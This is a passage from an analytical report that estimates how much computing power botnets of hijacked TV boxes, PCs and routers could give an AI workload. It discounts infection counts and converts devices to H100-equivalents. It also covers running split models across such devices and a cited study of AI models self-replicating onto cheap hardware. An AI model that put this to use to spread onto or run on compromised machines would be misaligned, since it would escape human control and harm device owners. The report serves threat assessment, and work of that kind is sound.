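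At the other extreme, some malware comes with the device. According to Claremont Graduate University (2025), some devices in BadBox 2.0, another botnet of Android devices, left the factory infected, others downloaded the malware when first switched on, and the rest caught it when their owners installed an infected app. Restarting doesn't remove XCPE. According to Help Net Security, it reinstalls itself from a protected part of the box's storage, and its operators had been making it harder to remove since August 2026. Most owners have no reason to suspect the box, so it probably stays infected until they unplug or replace it.

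When devices stay infected only briefly, the operator loses more than the machines that leave. The 85-minute download in the earlier reinforcement-learning example would use up nearly a quarter of a six-hour infection before the device did any useful work. Downloading a 4 GB model at the same speed would take about five minutes. A device that leaves can also interrupt work that other machines depend on, though how much this matters depends on how the operator divides up the model.

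The number online also rises and falls through the day, as people switch devices on at home and at work. Böck and colleagues note that even botnets of household gadgets follow this pattern. In a worldwide botnet, the total varies less than it does in any one place, because evening in one country partly makes up for night in another. But this doesn't raise the average. If each PC is on for eight hours a day, on average a third of them are online, wherever they are.

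For PCs, the best comparison is the volunteer computers that Anderson and Fedak measured, which were on 81% of the time. That figure is likely to be too high for hijacked PCs, because many volunteers probably left their computers running in order to contribute. Routers normally run all day, and TV boxes may stay plugged in when nobody is watching.

### Rival operators and takedowns

Operators also take devices from each other. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Aisuru seeded Kimwolf in October 2025, and that several newer botnets copied Kimwolf's way of spreading and competed for the same vulnerable devices. Adding the 700,000 devices reported for Aisuru in 2025 to a later figure for Kimwolf could therefore count some devices twice. Competition also limits growth, since a device taken from a rival adds nothing to the total.

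A botnet can also break up while its devices stay infected. In January 2026, Synthient disclosed the weakness Kimwolf was using to spread. Dozens of companies that rent out home internet connections then fixed their networks, which according to Krebs helped split Kimwolf into much smaller pieces. An AI workload that needs many machines to cooperate can use only the devices that one operator controls, so three million devices divided among four botnets are less useful to it than three million in one.

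Investigators can also cut an operator off from a whole botnet in one operation. Sality had no central server to seize, because its machines passed instructions directly to each other. CrowdStrike says investigators corrupted the lists the machines used to find one another, so each machine gradually lost contact with the operator. The malware stayed on the machines, as it does with XCPE, which invidis reports only the manufacturer or platform owner can remove, unless the device is replaced. After a takedown, the number of infected machines can stay high while the operator has almost no capacity.

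It is hard to predict how long a botnet will last. Sality lasted more than two decades, although Europol worked against it from 2017, and 911 S5 ran for about eight years. Kimwolf appeared in October 2025, and authorities seized its control servers the following March. Its record-breaking attacks on websites had made it conspicuous, and an operator who used the machines quietly might keep them for longer. Still, Kimwolf's five months is not much more than the 100 days assumed in the calculation for the hypothetical botnet.

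Some operators rebuild their botnets after a takedown. According to CrowdStrike's *Farewell to Kelihos and ZOMBIE SPIDER*, researchers took over the Waledac botnet in September 2010, and its successor, Kelihos, appeared three months later. Kelihos survived several takeovers, each followed by a sturdier version, and the last version had about 40,000 machines when US authorities ended it in April 2017. When the FBI moved against another botnet, KV-botnet, in December 2023, its operators launched a short burst of new activity, which Lumen interprets in *KV-botnet* as an attempt to fight the takedown. Martin (2026) says in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* that it is unclear whether Sality's operator will try again.

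Takedowns also reduce the supply of machines for everyone who buys access to them. Google's action against IPIDEA, a network that relayed traffic through people's home devices, cut the pool available to criminals by millions of devices, according to iTnews' *Google busts giant IPIDEA residential proxy network*. A buyer who wanted those devices for an AI workload would have lost access to them even if the takedown was not aimed at that buyer.

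### A rule for discounting a headline count

The rule has four steps, and the order matters because each step needs the result of the one before.

1. Find out what the figure counts. If it counts addresses over a month or less, divide by 1 + T/7, where T is the number of days. If the period is longer, look for a count of machines at a known date instead.
2. If the figure covers all machines infected over a period, divide by 1 + T/L, where L is the average number of days a machine stays infected. Skip this step for a count taken on one date.
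3. Keep only the machines that one operator still controls. Leave out devices infected with other malware, and count a botnet as zero after a successful takedown.
4. Multiply by the share online at once. Where nobody has measured it, try values from 0.3 to 0.9.

XCPE is a good case to try, because Trend AI's count covers a known period. It found about 1.47 million infected devices in roughly 120 days. invidis gives these as devices, so the first step leaves the figure alone. (Had they been addresses, the 28-day factor of five alone would have left fewer than 300,000 machines, and the true factor for 120 days would be larger still.)

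The second step requires the average time a box stays infected. Nobody has published that figure for XCPE, but malware that survives a restart should last a long time. If the average is a year, the divisor is 1 + 120/365, or 1.33, which leaves about 1.1 million boxes infected at a time. If it is 90 days, the divisor is 2.33, which leaves 630,000.

The third step excludes the 10 million devices infected with other malware. The calculation assumes that Videostrong could have used every box, although Videostrong's customers ran their own programs on the boxes and might not have left the memory and processor time free.

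If 60% of the infected boxes are online at any moment, about 660,000 are available at once. Shares from 30% to 90% give 330,000 to 1 million, and a 30% share combined with a 90-day stay in the botnet lowers the result to about 190,000. Trend AI believes its count is too low, so the true number could be higher. The estimate is therefore between about 200,000 and a little over a million boxes before the takedown, and zero after it. The headline figure of 1.3 million was reasonable by botnet standards.

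## Convert machines into processing power and memory

A server with eight H100s has about 8 million times the peak speed of a home router, so the mix of machines in a botnet matters more than their number. The table describes one typical machine in each of five classes. The values are assumptions, rounded from the specifications of common hardware, and real machines can differ from them by a factor of three or more.

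| Class | Peak FLOP/s | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Upload speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router or camera | 1e9 | 128 MB | 1 GB/s | 10–60 Mbit/s |
| Android TV box | 5e10 | 2 GB | 5 GB/s | 10–60 Mbit/s |
| Office PC | 4e11 | 8 GB | 50 GB/s | 60 Mbit/s or more, shared with the office |
| Gaming PC with a graphics card | 5e13 | 8–12 GB on the card | 300 GB/s | 60 Mbit/s |
| Server with eight H100s | 8e15 | 640 GB on the GPUs | 27 TB/s | 10 Gbit/s |

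The peak speed of an ordinary processor is its number of cores times its clock speed times the operations each core can start per clock cycle. The office PC in the table has four cores running at 3 billion cycles a second. Each core can start two instructions per cycle, and each instruction multiplies and adds eight pairs of 32-bit numbers, so a core performs 32 operations per cycle. The PC's peak speed is therefore 3.8e11 FLOP/s.

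Graphics cards are much faster because they have thousands of simple arithmetic units. Since 2018, Nvidia's RTX cards have also had matrix units, which only multiply blocks of low-precision numbers, the main operation in a language model. On a mid-range card, the ordinary units reach about 1e13 FLOP/s and the matrix units about 5e13 in 16-bit arithmetic. The H100's 1e15 also comes from matrix units, so 5e13 is the right figure to compare with it. The earlier worked example assumed 1e13 for gaming PCs, about a fifth of the 5e13 figure.

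Routers and cameras add very little computing power. Many have a single core running below 1 GHz, and some chips have no hardware for floating-point arithmetic, so each such operation takes dozens of ordinary instructions. They also have too little memory to run a useful language model.

### Three million TV boxes

TV boxes make a good central example because they are the most numerous machines in recent botnets. Suppose an operator controls 3 million of them, and assume each performs 10 GFLOP/s (1e10 FLOP/s). Together they reach 3e16 FLOP/s, the peak speed of about 30 H100s, which is slightly less than that of four servers with eight H100s each.

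The design of a real chip provides a check on the 10 GFLOP/s figure. Cheap TV boxes commonly use processors with four Cortex-A53 cores, a low-power Arm design, running at around 1.5 GHz. Each core can multiply and add four pairs of 32-bit numbers per cycle, which is eight operations. Four cores therefore have a peak of 48 GFLOP/s, and 3 million boxes have a combined peak of 1.4e17 FLOP/s, or 144 H100s. The small graphics unit on the same chip would add some computation, though probably less than the processor.

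The assumed 10 GFLOP/s is about a fifth of the calculated peak of 48 GFLOP/s, which makes it a reasonable guess at the speed a box could sustain. Estimates need a utilisation discount only if they start from the peak.

Treating every machine as a TV box overstates the combined peak. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Kimwolf had taken over more than 2 million Android devices, mostly off-brand smart TVs and set-top boxes. The other devices in the four botnets that US authorities disrupted in March 2026 included video recorders, webcams and Wi-Fi routers. If 2 million of the 3 million devices were TV boxes and the rest were routers and cameras, the combined peak would fall from 144 H100s to 97, of which the routers and cameras would supply only one.

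The boxes compare much better on total memory. At 2 GB each, 3 million of them hold 6 petabytes, while 144 H100s hold less than 12 terabytes. But adding up the boxes' memory has the same flaw as Gutmann's comparison of Storm with BlueGene/L, because no processor can use memory in another box as if it were its own. Android and its apps also take up part of the 2 GB. About 1 GB per box might be free (an assumption), so the boxes offer 3 million separate pieces of 1 GB.

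A box's memory is surprisingly fast relative to its processor. Each second, a box can read about 5 GB from memory and perform 1e10 operations, or two operations per byte. An H100 can perform about 300 operations per byte. A model stored at one byte per parameter needs two operations per byte, so when serving one request at a time, a box's processor and memory would be equally busy, while an H100 would spend almost all its time waiting for memory.

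Together, 3 million boxes read memory about as fast as 4,500 H100s. The comparison with 30 H100s therefore understates what the boxes could do with a model that fits in 1 GB, at least against H100s that serve one request at a time. It overstates what they could do in training or with any larger model.

Upload speed is harder to estimate, but one attack gives a rough lower limit. According to The Hacker News, Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from traffic floods, attributed a flood of 31.4 terabits per second in November 2025 to Aisuru and Kimwolf. If 3 million devices took part, each would have sent about 10 megabits per second, while 700,000 devices would have needed to send 45 megabits per second each. That range is consistent with the 60 megabits per second that Epoch AI takes as typical for homes. The flood lasted only 35 seconds, though, and a device couldn't send at that rate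 all day without slowing down everything else on its home connection.

### Graphics cards are rare and dominate the total

At peak speed, about 2,900 gaming PCs match 3 million TV boxes. An estimate for a botnet that includes PCs therefore depends mostly on the share of those PCs with a graphics card suitable for AI work.

None of the device types reported for the four botnets has a separate graphics card, and neither do the TV boxes in XCPE, so the share of devices with one is close to zero among the largest recent botnets. PC botnets include some machines with cards, but the PC botnets that investigators have counted recently are much smaller. Assuming 5% of the 15,000 machines left in Sality had a modern gaming card, those 750 cards together would have had about a quarter of the combined peak speed of 3 million TV boxes.

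Valve, the company behind the Steam games store, publishes the best-known survey of consumer graphics cards. The results for November 2026, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布* (2026), give these shares by card memory:

| Card memory | Share in November 2026 | Change since October |
|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 35.0% | +8.1 points |
| 12 GB | 20.8% | +7.9 points |
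| 16 GB | 17.1% | −9.3 points |
| 24 GB | 2.3% | −3.1 points |

About three-quarters of the surveyed PCs had a card with one of these four memory sizes. The most common card, Nvidia's RTX 5070, was in only 3.7% of PCs, and the five models that IT之家 lists as the most popular were together in less than 17%. All five are RTX cards, so they have matrix units.

The monthly changes are too large to reflect real purchases. The share of 16 GB cards fell from 26.4% to 17.1%, which would require about a third of their owners to switch to a different size within a month. IT之家 attributes the shift to the spread of new mainstream cards, but people don't replace their hardware that quickly. In August 2026, *Why Steam's 16GB VRAM Milestone Tells Only Part Of The GPU Story* (Lilly, 2026) had already suggested that the rise of 16 GB cards to first place might be an anomaly in the survey data.

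PC Gamer's *Valve owns up to inaccurate Steam Hardware Survey findings* (2026) reports that Valve fixed a bug that gave the wrong memory size for some cards. When a PC has more than one graphics chip, such as a laptop with a basic chip built into the processor and a separate card, the survey now records the one with the most memory, which is the right choice for estimating AI capacity. Because the results swung between October and November, the safest estimate is that between a fifth and a third of the surveyed PCs have 16 or 24 GB of graphics memory.

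Even a perfect survey of Steam users would overstate the share of infected PCs with a suitable graphics card, because people who buy games are far more likely to own one than people who use a PC for email and spreadsheets. As a rough correction, suppose one PC in ten belongs to a Steam user, three-quarters of those have a suitable card, and 2% of all other PCs do. The share across all PCs is then 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.02, or about 9%. The one-in-ten and 2% figures are assumptions.

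Infected PCs probably have fewer modern cards than PCs in general, since old machines that no longer receive security updates are easier to infect. Their cards are likely to be older too. The GTX 980, a high-end card from 2014, has no matrix units and reaches about 5e12 FLOP/s, a tenth of the value in the table. For a botnet of ordinary PCs, it seems reasonable to try values from 2% to 10% for the share with a modern card.

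The next table applies those shares to a million PCs, counting every PC's processor at 4e11 FLOP/s and every card at 5e13.

| Share with a modern card | Processors | Cards | Cards' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 400 H100-equivalents | 0 | 0% |
| 2% | 400 | 1,000 | 71% |
| 5% | 400 | 2,500 | 86% |
| 10% | 400 | 5,000 | 93% |

If 5% of the PCs have graphics cards, the total is seven times what it would be if none did. An estimate that lists a million PCs without giving that share therefore leaves most of the total unknown.

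PCs without graphics cards can contribute even less to training than the table implies. *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov et al., 2021) describes a system for training a model on volunteers' computers. In that system, machines without a graphics card do no training work. They can only help combine the results from the other machines, which uses their internet connections but very little of their processing power.

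### Why processors fall short of their peak

Part of the shortfall comes from the number format. A chip that handles 128 bits at a time can work on four 32-bit numbers, eight 16-bit numbers or sixteen 8-bit numbers, so halving the precision should double the speed if the chip has instructions for the shorter format. The Cortex-A53 can store 16-bit floating-point numbers but has to convert them to 32 bits to calculate with them. Its successors can calculate with them directly, and some also have an instruction, missing from the A53, that multiplies 8-bit numbers and adds up the products.

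Graphics cards without matrix units have a similar problem, as most cards from before 2018 gain little or no arithmetic speed from 16-bit numbers. Storing a model in fewer bits still saves memory on all these chips and reduces the time spent reading the parameters, but it doesn't raise the peak speed of the arithmetic.

Published speeds can also refer to a number format that AI work doesn't use. The LINPACK supercomputer benchmark uses 64-bit numbers, which consumer graphics cards handle very slowly. Comparing a supercomputer's LINPACK score with a gaming card's 16-bit peak therefore makes the card look much better than it is.

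Slow memory often costs more speed than a missing number format, as it did for the PC in the first worked example.

Heat limits small devices in particular. A TV box usually has no fan, and its chip was designed to decode video, which dedicated circuits do with little power. When all four cores run heavy arithmetic, the chip heats up and lowers its clock speed to avoid overheating. If, for illustration, the clock falls from 1.5 to 1 GHz, the chip's peak processing power falls by a third. Laptops have the same problem to a lesser degree, and the laptop version of Nvidia's RTX 4060 is one of the most common graphics cards in the Steam survey.

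Owners who notice something wrong with a hijacked device may restart, repair or replace it, and the operator then loses all of its capacity. At full load, a TV box drops frames during a film, and a gaming PC gets loud and hot. The owner's electricity bill also rises. Assuming a graphics card draws 200 watts around the clock and electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the card uses 4.8 kilowatt-hours a day, which costs nearly a dollar. The owner's own programs also use part of the machine whenever it is on.

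Memory is even harder to share than processor time. Two programs competing for a processor both slow down, but when a game and a language model compete for a graphics card's 8 GB, one of them may not start, or it may spill into the PC's main memory and run many times slower.

### What the hash rate of a mining botnet measures

When infected machines mine cryptocurrency, investigators may be able to measure how much processing power the operator actually gets from them. A miner repeats a fixed calculation, called a hash, until a result qualifies for a reward. Most miners join a pool, which combines their work and divides the payments, and many pools publish the hash rate, the number of hashes per second, for each payment address. Investigators who extract the operator's payment address from the malware can look up the botnet's hash rate at these pools.

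That figure already accounts for all the losses described so far. Machines that are off, overheated, busy with their owner's work or no longer infected add nothing to it.

A botnet's share of peak is its hash rate divided by the combined speed its machines would reach if they all ran the same calculation at full load. In an invented example, a pool records 30 million hashes per second for a botnet of 100,000 PCs, and a similar PC achieves 2,000 hashes per second in a test. The botnet then does the work of 15,000 PCs running full-time, or 15% of its theoretical maximum. If half the PCs are online at any moment, those PCs work at an average of 30% of their full speed.

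At 4e11 FLOP/s each, 15,000 full-time PCs have a combined peak of 6e15 FLOP/s, the same as six H100s. The 15% already accounts for machines that are off, so multiplying by the share online would count that loss twice.

When investigators know only how many coins the operator earned, they can estimate the botnet's hash rate from its share of all the coins paid out. If the operator collected 1% of the coins paid out in a day, while all miners together ran at 3 billion hashes per second, the botnet must have contributed about 30 million hashes per second.

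The method has several weak points:

- An operator who uses several payment addresses looks smaller than they are.
- The machine count has to come from the same date as the hash rate. Dividing by all the machines ever infected makes the share far too low.
- A few powerful servers can produce much of the total, so the average says little about a typical machine.
- The test speed has to match the infected hardware, because a new PC can mine several times faster than an old one.

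The usefulness of a hash rate also depends on the currency. Bitcoin miners use chips that can only compute Bitcoin's hash, so a Bitcoin hash rate can't be converted to FLOP/s. Monero, a currency popular with botnet operators, uses a calculation designed to run best on ordinary processors. The calculation needs about 2 GB of memory to run at full speed, so a TV box would mine slowly even if its processor were idle. A botnet's Monero hash rate is therefore a fairly good guide to the processor time its operator controls on PCs, but a poor one on smaller devices.

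Mining is also close to the ideal workload for scattered machines, because each one works alone and is unaffected when another drops out. AI workloads that need the machines to work together will get a smaller share of their capacity, so a mining botnet's result is best treated as an upper limit.

### What Folding@home's record counted

Folding@home's peak of 2.43e18 FLOP/s in April 2020 equals 2,430 H100s at face value, but the figure depends on several counting choices that make it hard to compare with AI hardware.

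A total for computing power depends on what counts as one operation. Folding@home's *FLOPS* explains that the project publishes two totals. The "native" total counts each operation as the graphics card performs it, so an exponential counts as one. The "x86" total counts how many operations an ordinary PC processor would need for the same result, so an exponential counts as 20 and a square root as 15. Additions and multiplications count the same in both and make up most of the work, so the x86 total is only about twice as high.

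The April record of 2.43e18 FLOP/s is an x86 total. AnandTech's *Folding@home Reaches Exascale* (2020) reproduced the project's figures for 25 March 2020, which listed Windows machines at 6.8e17 FLOP/s native and 1.38e18 x86. Dividing the April record by the same x86-to-native ratio gives about 1.2e18 native. That agrees with the forum thread *New Stats Update 4/8/20* (2020), in which a user called foldy put the native speed at 1.18e18. AI work consists almost entirely of multiplications and additions, so the native total is the right one to use.

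The second choice is the period over which to count devices. AnandTech reports that the project counted every device that had returned a result in the previous 50 days, even though many were offline at any given time. *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter et al., 2021), the project's own paper on its coronavirus work, instead uses a three-day period and reports a peak of 1.01e18 FLOP/s, which is still an x86 figure.

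Kryś and colleagues cite 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million processors, which match this three-day count. The 4.8 million are processor cores, and a PC has several, so there were far fewer PCs. Dividing 2.43e18 FLOP/s by 280,000 GPUs gives 8.7e12 FLOP/s per GPU, about two and a half times the speed the project assumed.

Zimmerman and colleagues assumed that speed. They multiplied the number of devices by a fixed speed for each type: 1.27e10 FLOP/s per processor core and 1.67e12 native FLOP/s, or 3.53e12 x86 FLOP/s, per GPU. The earlier statistics seem to use the same method, since applying the native speeds to the Windows machines in AnandTech's table gives 7e17 FLOP/s, within 3% of the published native total. The record is therefore a count of machines multiplied by fixed speeds, and doesn't measure how much work the machines did.

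With native speeds, the three-day count comes to about 5.3e17 FLOP/s, less than a quarter of the famous figure. But the assumed speeds are deliberately low. Zimmerman and colleagues note that a GTX 980 can achieve 5e12 FLOP/s native, three times the speed they assume, and that each core of Intel's 2013 Core i7-4770K can achieve 4.6e10 FLOP/s. If every GPU and core had matched those speeds, the total would have been about 1.6e18 FLOP/s. The true figure is probably between the two totals.

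The last adjustment is for precision. FAHBench, a program that tests graphics cards on Folding@home's calculations, is based on 32-bit arithmetic because the project uses it. At its 32-bit speed, the network was worth 530 to 1,600 H100-equivalents. Volunteers' RTX cards could have run AI work faster than that by using their matrix units, so 1,600 isn't a hard limit.

In the March 2020 table, Windows volunteers had 82 GPUs for every 100 processors. At the assumed speed, the 4.8 million processor cores alone supply 6.1e16 FLOP/s, about as much as 61 H100s. AnandTech's table implies an average of 7.6 cores per processor, so those cores would have belonged to roughly 630,000 computers. For a botnet of office PCs, 61 H100s is a much better reference point than 2,430.

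BOINC's volunteer network confirms how much the hardware mix matters. Diskin and colleagues report that in March 2020 it drew 4.15e16 FLOP/s from more than 790,000 active computers, or about 5.3e10 each. They credit Folding@home with more than 700,000 volunteers the following month, and its native total is about 1.7e12 FLOP/s per volunteer, over 30 times as much. Some of that gap comes from the projects' different counting methods, but multiplying a number of infected PCs by Folding@home's average still assumes that those PCs have the same graphics cards as its volunteers' machines.

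### Choosing a share for each class

The volunteer figures also suggest how much of a PC's peak speed to count. Folding@home assumes each core runs at 13% of the 9.6e10 FLOP/s that a core in the table's office PC could reach. BOINC's computers averaged 14% of the office PC's total peak, even though some had graphics cards. For graphics cards, Folding@home assumes a third of the speed a GTX 980 can achieve.

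The last table applies a rough share of peak performance to each class of machine and compares the result with an H100 in a data centre. The H100's share is half, close to the 45% calculated for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B run. The share for gaming PCs is lower than a third because matrix units are harder to keep supplied with data than ordinary units. All the shares are assumptions, and they apply only while a machine is online.

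| Class | Share of peak | Speed obtained | Machines needed to match one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router or camera | 10% | 1e8 FLOP/s | 5 million |
| Android TV box | 20% | 1e10 FLOP/s | 50,000 |
| Office PC | 15% | 6e10 FLOP/s | about 8,000 |
| Gaming PC with a graphics card | 20% | 1e13 FLOP/s | 50 |
| Server with eight H100s | 50% | 4e15 FLOP/s | one-eighth |

By this measure, 3 million TV boxes would match 60 H100s in a data centre if all were online, twice the number obtained by comparing them with the H100's peak. With 60% online, they would match 36. Five servers can hold that many H100s, so adding five such servers to the botnet would double its capacity while barely changing its device count.

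## Judge which AI models hijacked machines could run

A machine that holds a whole model can generate text without waiting for any other machine. The simplest way to use a botnet for inference is therefore to put a complete model on each machine, send each machine a prompt and collect the text later.

### The speed limit for one machine

Because the processor has to read every active parameter for each token, a machine that serves one request at a time has an upper speed limit:

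tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The typical TV box reads 5 GB per second. A model with 1 billion parameters takes up 0.5 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so the box can generate at most 10 tokens a second. An office PC that reads 50 GB per second can generate at most about 12 tokens a second with a 4 GB model. A graphics card with 8 GB of memory needs some of it for the text being processed and for the screen, so 6 GB is a reasonable size for the model. If the card reads 300 GB per second, it can generate at most 50 tokens a second.

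On slow processors, speed can limit model size before memory does. The table shows the sustained speed assumed for each class of machine, divided by two operations per parameter.

| Machine | Model at 4 bits | Memory limit | Arithmetic limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV box | 1 billion parameters | 10 tokens/s | 5 tokens/s |
| Office PC | 8 billion parameters | 12 tokens/s | 4 tokens/s |
| 8 GB graphics card | 12 billion parameters | 50 tokens/s | about 400 tokens/s |

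The office PC's arithmetic limit is probably too low, because it comes from volunteers' computers that were also doing their owners' work. A PC that nobody is using should generate between 4 and 12 tokens a second. The estimate for the TV box is probably too high, because many boxes have so little free memory that a model of 500 million parameters is a safer assumption than one of a billion.

Measurements fit the formula well for conventional models. In the forum thread *Testing Every Gemma 4 LLM on Radxa ROCK 5C*, a user ran Google's Gemma 4 31B, a 17.3 GB file at 4 bits, on a small Arm board and got 1.42 tokens a second. The board was therefore reading about 25 GB per second, five times the TV box's rate. Switching on the board's separate AI processor lowered the speed to 1.06 tokens a second. The two processors share memory, so the extra one couldn't raise the limit set by memory speed.

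Mixture-of-experts models fall further short of the formula's limit. Gemma 4 26B-A4B has 25.2 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion for each token, according to Jetson AI Lab's *Gemma 4 26B-A4B*. At 4 bits it reads about 2 GB per token, so an office PC could in theory generate about 25 tokens a second. AI Productivity's *Gemma 4 26B Runs at 7 Tokens/Sec on a $150 CPU-Only Desktop* reports about 7 on a used PC with a 2018 processor and no graphics card. The blog post *Gemma 4 26B on a consumer GPU* reports 138 tokens a second on an RTX 5070 Ti, whose memory could in theory support about 450. Both machines reached roughly 30% of the limit (assuming the PC also used 4 bits), so it is sensible to divide the formula's answer by three for this type of model.

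The $150 computer that generated seven tokens a second had 32 GB of memory. The model file that ran on the RTX 5070 Ti takes up 13.6 GB, so neither the typical office PC nor an 8 GB card could hold it in memory.

Results from phones don't carry over to TV boxes either. Google's *Blazing fast on-device GenAI with LiteRT-LM* reports 52 tokens a second for Gemma 4 E2B on an Android device's GPU. At 4 bits, that model reads roughly 1 GB of memory per token, so the device must have read memory about ten times as fast as the TV box can.

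### What models of these sizes can do

A model with a billion parameters can sort messages into categories, pull names and dates out of a text, or write short, formulaic paragraphs. It makes many factual mistakes and loses track of long instructions. Models of 8 to 30 billion parameters are much more useful, and they have improved quickly.

*Small models, big threats* measured that improvement using benchmark results for more than 5,000 open models. The model size needed to average 35% on six tests of reasoning, mathematics and following instructions fell about tenfold in a year. A score of 35% isn't high, but the best model on the same leaderboard reached only 52%. The paper warns that developers may have tuned their models to the tests, which would make the scores overstate what the models can do elsewhere. It also cites more direct evidence from a 2025 study with human participants, in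 which models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group.

Longer tasks are harder for small models. *Gemma 4 26B on a consumer GPU* includes results from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether a model can choose the right software tool and give it the right inputs. Gemma scored 89% on the standard questions and 64% on the "live" set, which uses requests from real users. It scored 45% on conversations with several turns. Errors accumulate over many steps, so a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 20 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time.

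*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), an Anthropic study, found the same pattern. Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, got a language model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps in a longer task, spreading across a test network, but made mistakes when they had to do all the steps in order.

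GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model that finished the job reliably. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that it has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than 1 TB, and that the researchers had to run it on a separate server. Even at 4 bits per parameter, one copy would need 372 TV boxes, each with 1 GB free.

Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. The researchers treat that date as a rough estimate, according to IT-Administrator's *Billighardware als KI-Brutstätte*. Most hijacked devices can't hold even a 30-billion-parameter model, so the operator would have to split it between several of them.

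### How Petals split a model across the internet

Petals, which the open research collaboration BigScience released in 2022, was the first widely known system for running a very large model on strangers' computers. Volunteers lent their graphics cards to run BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters in 70 layers. A language model processes each token through its layers in order, so it is natural to split the model between layers.

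1. Each volunteer's machine, called a server, downloads as many consecutive layers as its memory can hold. At one byte per parameter, BLOOM takes up 176 GB, so 22 cards with 8 GB each could just hold it.
2. The server lists its layers in a directory that the participants maintain together. A new server picks the layers that currently have the least capacity.
3. A user's computer, called the client, looks in the directory and chooses a chain of servers that covers all the layers with as little delay as possible.
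4. The client converts the prompt into lists of numbers and sends them to the first server. That server runs its layers and returns the result, which the client sends to the next server. After the last server, the client works out the next token and starts again.
5. Each server keeps its intermediate results for the request, so the client only has to send the newest token's numbers each time.

When a server leaves, its stored results are lost. The client keeps a copy of everything it has sent to each server, so it can find a replacement with the same layers and resend the inputs. The replacement rebuilds the lost results, and the text continues from where it stopped. The user sees a pause whose length depends on how much text the model has already processed.

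Petals ran BLOOM at about 0.8 tokens a second in its developers' test on 14 servers in Europe and North America. Later versions reached up to 6 tokens a second with Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. A single graphics card can also run BLOOM by loading its layers one after another from the PC's main memory, but moving 176 GB at 32 GB per second takes 5.5 seconds for each token. Petals was therefore at least four times as fast.

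These speeds date from 2022 and 2023 and came from volunteers with good graphics cards who chose to leave them running. Later systems have kept the basic design. Parallax, which Gradient released in 2025, also assigns layers to scattered machines and builds a chain for each request. Its main improvement is in how it assigns the layers and builds the chains.

### Why delay adds up

A model needs each token before it can start on the next. In a split model, every token has to pass through the whole chain of machines first, and each hop from one machine to another adds a delay. Fifty milliseconds is a reasonable figure for a message between two homes in different cities. With ten hops, a token spends half a second travelling, so one stream of text can't exceed 2 tokens a second even if the machines do their calculations instantly. Adding time for the calculations gives a general formula:

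tokens per second for one stream = 1 ÷ (number of hops × delay per hop + total calculation time)

Faster internet connections barely speed up text generation, because the messages are small. BLOOM represents each token as 14,336 numbers, or about 14 KB at one byte each, which a 60-megabit connection sends in 2 milliseconds. Bandwidth matters more when the model reads the prompt. A prompt of 2,000 tokens produces about 29 MB of intermediate results, which take nearly 4 seconds to send over each hop between devices and almost 40 seconds over ten hops.

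Operators of any distributed system can raise its total output by running many streams at once. While one stream's token is at the fifth machine, the first machine can work on another stream. Operators can also batch several streams into one pass, as data centres do. With 32 streams in each batch, the ten-hop chain could produce 64 tokens a second in total, but each reader would still get 2 a second.

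Batching often makes individual streams slower. In the benchmark results in oMLX's *gemma-4-26B-A4B-it*, a Mac with Apple's M3 Ultra chip running Gemma 4 26B generated 84.5 tokens a second with one stream. With eight streams, it generated 233 tokens a second in total, or about 29 per stream.

Speculative decoding speeds up single streams. A small model on the client's machine predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. If an average of three tokens pass each check, the ten-hop chain produces up to 6 tokens a second instead of 2. Google has released small "drafter" models that do this for Gemma 4. But a drafter needs memory and processing time, which are scarce on a TV box, and the speedup shrinks when its predictions are often wrong.

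### Fifteen TV boxes

Zhou and Freeman's study also included the most relevant test of a split model on botnet-type hardware. According to IT-Administrator, the researchers connected 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, and ran two layers of Gemma 4 26B-A4B on each box. Together, the boxes generated 0.39 tokens a second, or one every 2.6 seconds.

At 4 bits per parameter, the model needs about 12.6 GB, or 0.84 GB per box, which fits in the roughly 1 GB assumed to be free on a TV box. The model ran more slowly than the hardware alone would suggest. At the assumed 1e10 FLOP/s per box, the arithmetic for one token takes 0.76 seconds, which leaves about 1.8 seconds per token unexplained, or 120 milliseconds per box. Passing data between the boxes, inefficient software and the usual losses of mixture-of-experts models could all have contributed.

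Boxes in separate homes would be even slower. If the test boxes shared one local network, moving them to separate homes with a 50-millisecond delay between each box and the next would add 0.75 seconds per token and lower the speed to 0.30 tokens a second.

IT-Administrator also extrapolates to a botnet the size of Kimwolf. Two million boxes could hold about 133,000 copies of the model and generate about 80,000 tokens a second in total, roughly as much as 40 H100s. That assumes 0.6 tokens a second per copy, about 50% faster than the group of 15 achieved. At the measured speed, the total would be 52,000 tokens a second. If 60% of the boxes were online at once, it would fall to about 31,000, equivalent to 16 H100s at the same conversion rate.

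Even the figure of 16 probably overstates the boxes' output relative to an H100, because it assumes that an H100 writes only 2,000 tokens a second with this model. An H100 reads about 3.4 TB per second, so the memory formula limits a single stream to about 1,800 tokens a second. With batching, a data centre can get several times that in total from the same chip.

The extrapolation also assumes that every group of 15 boxes stays complete. Assuming each box stays reachable for ten hours at a time on average, one of the 15 drops out about every 40 minutes, before the group has generated 1,000 tokens. The operator would need spare boxes with the right layers already loaded, which would leave fewer boxes to run other copies of the model. The replacement would also have to process the earlier text again, as in Petals.

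### Tasks that tolerate slow output

Whether these speeds are useful depends on how much text a task needs and how soon. The next table shows how long it takes to write the output for four tasks. The token counts are assumptions, and the times exclude reading the prompt.

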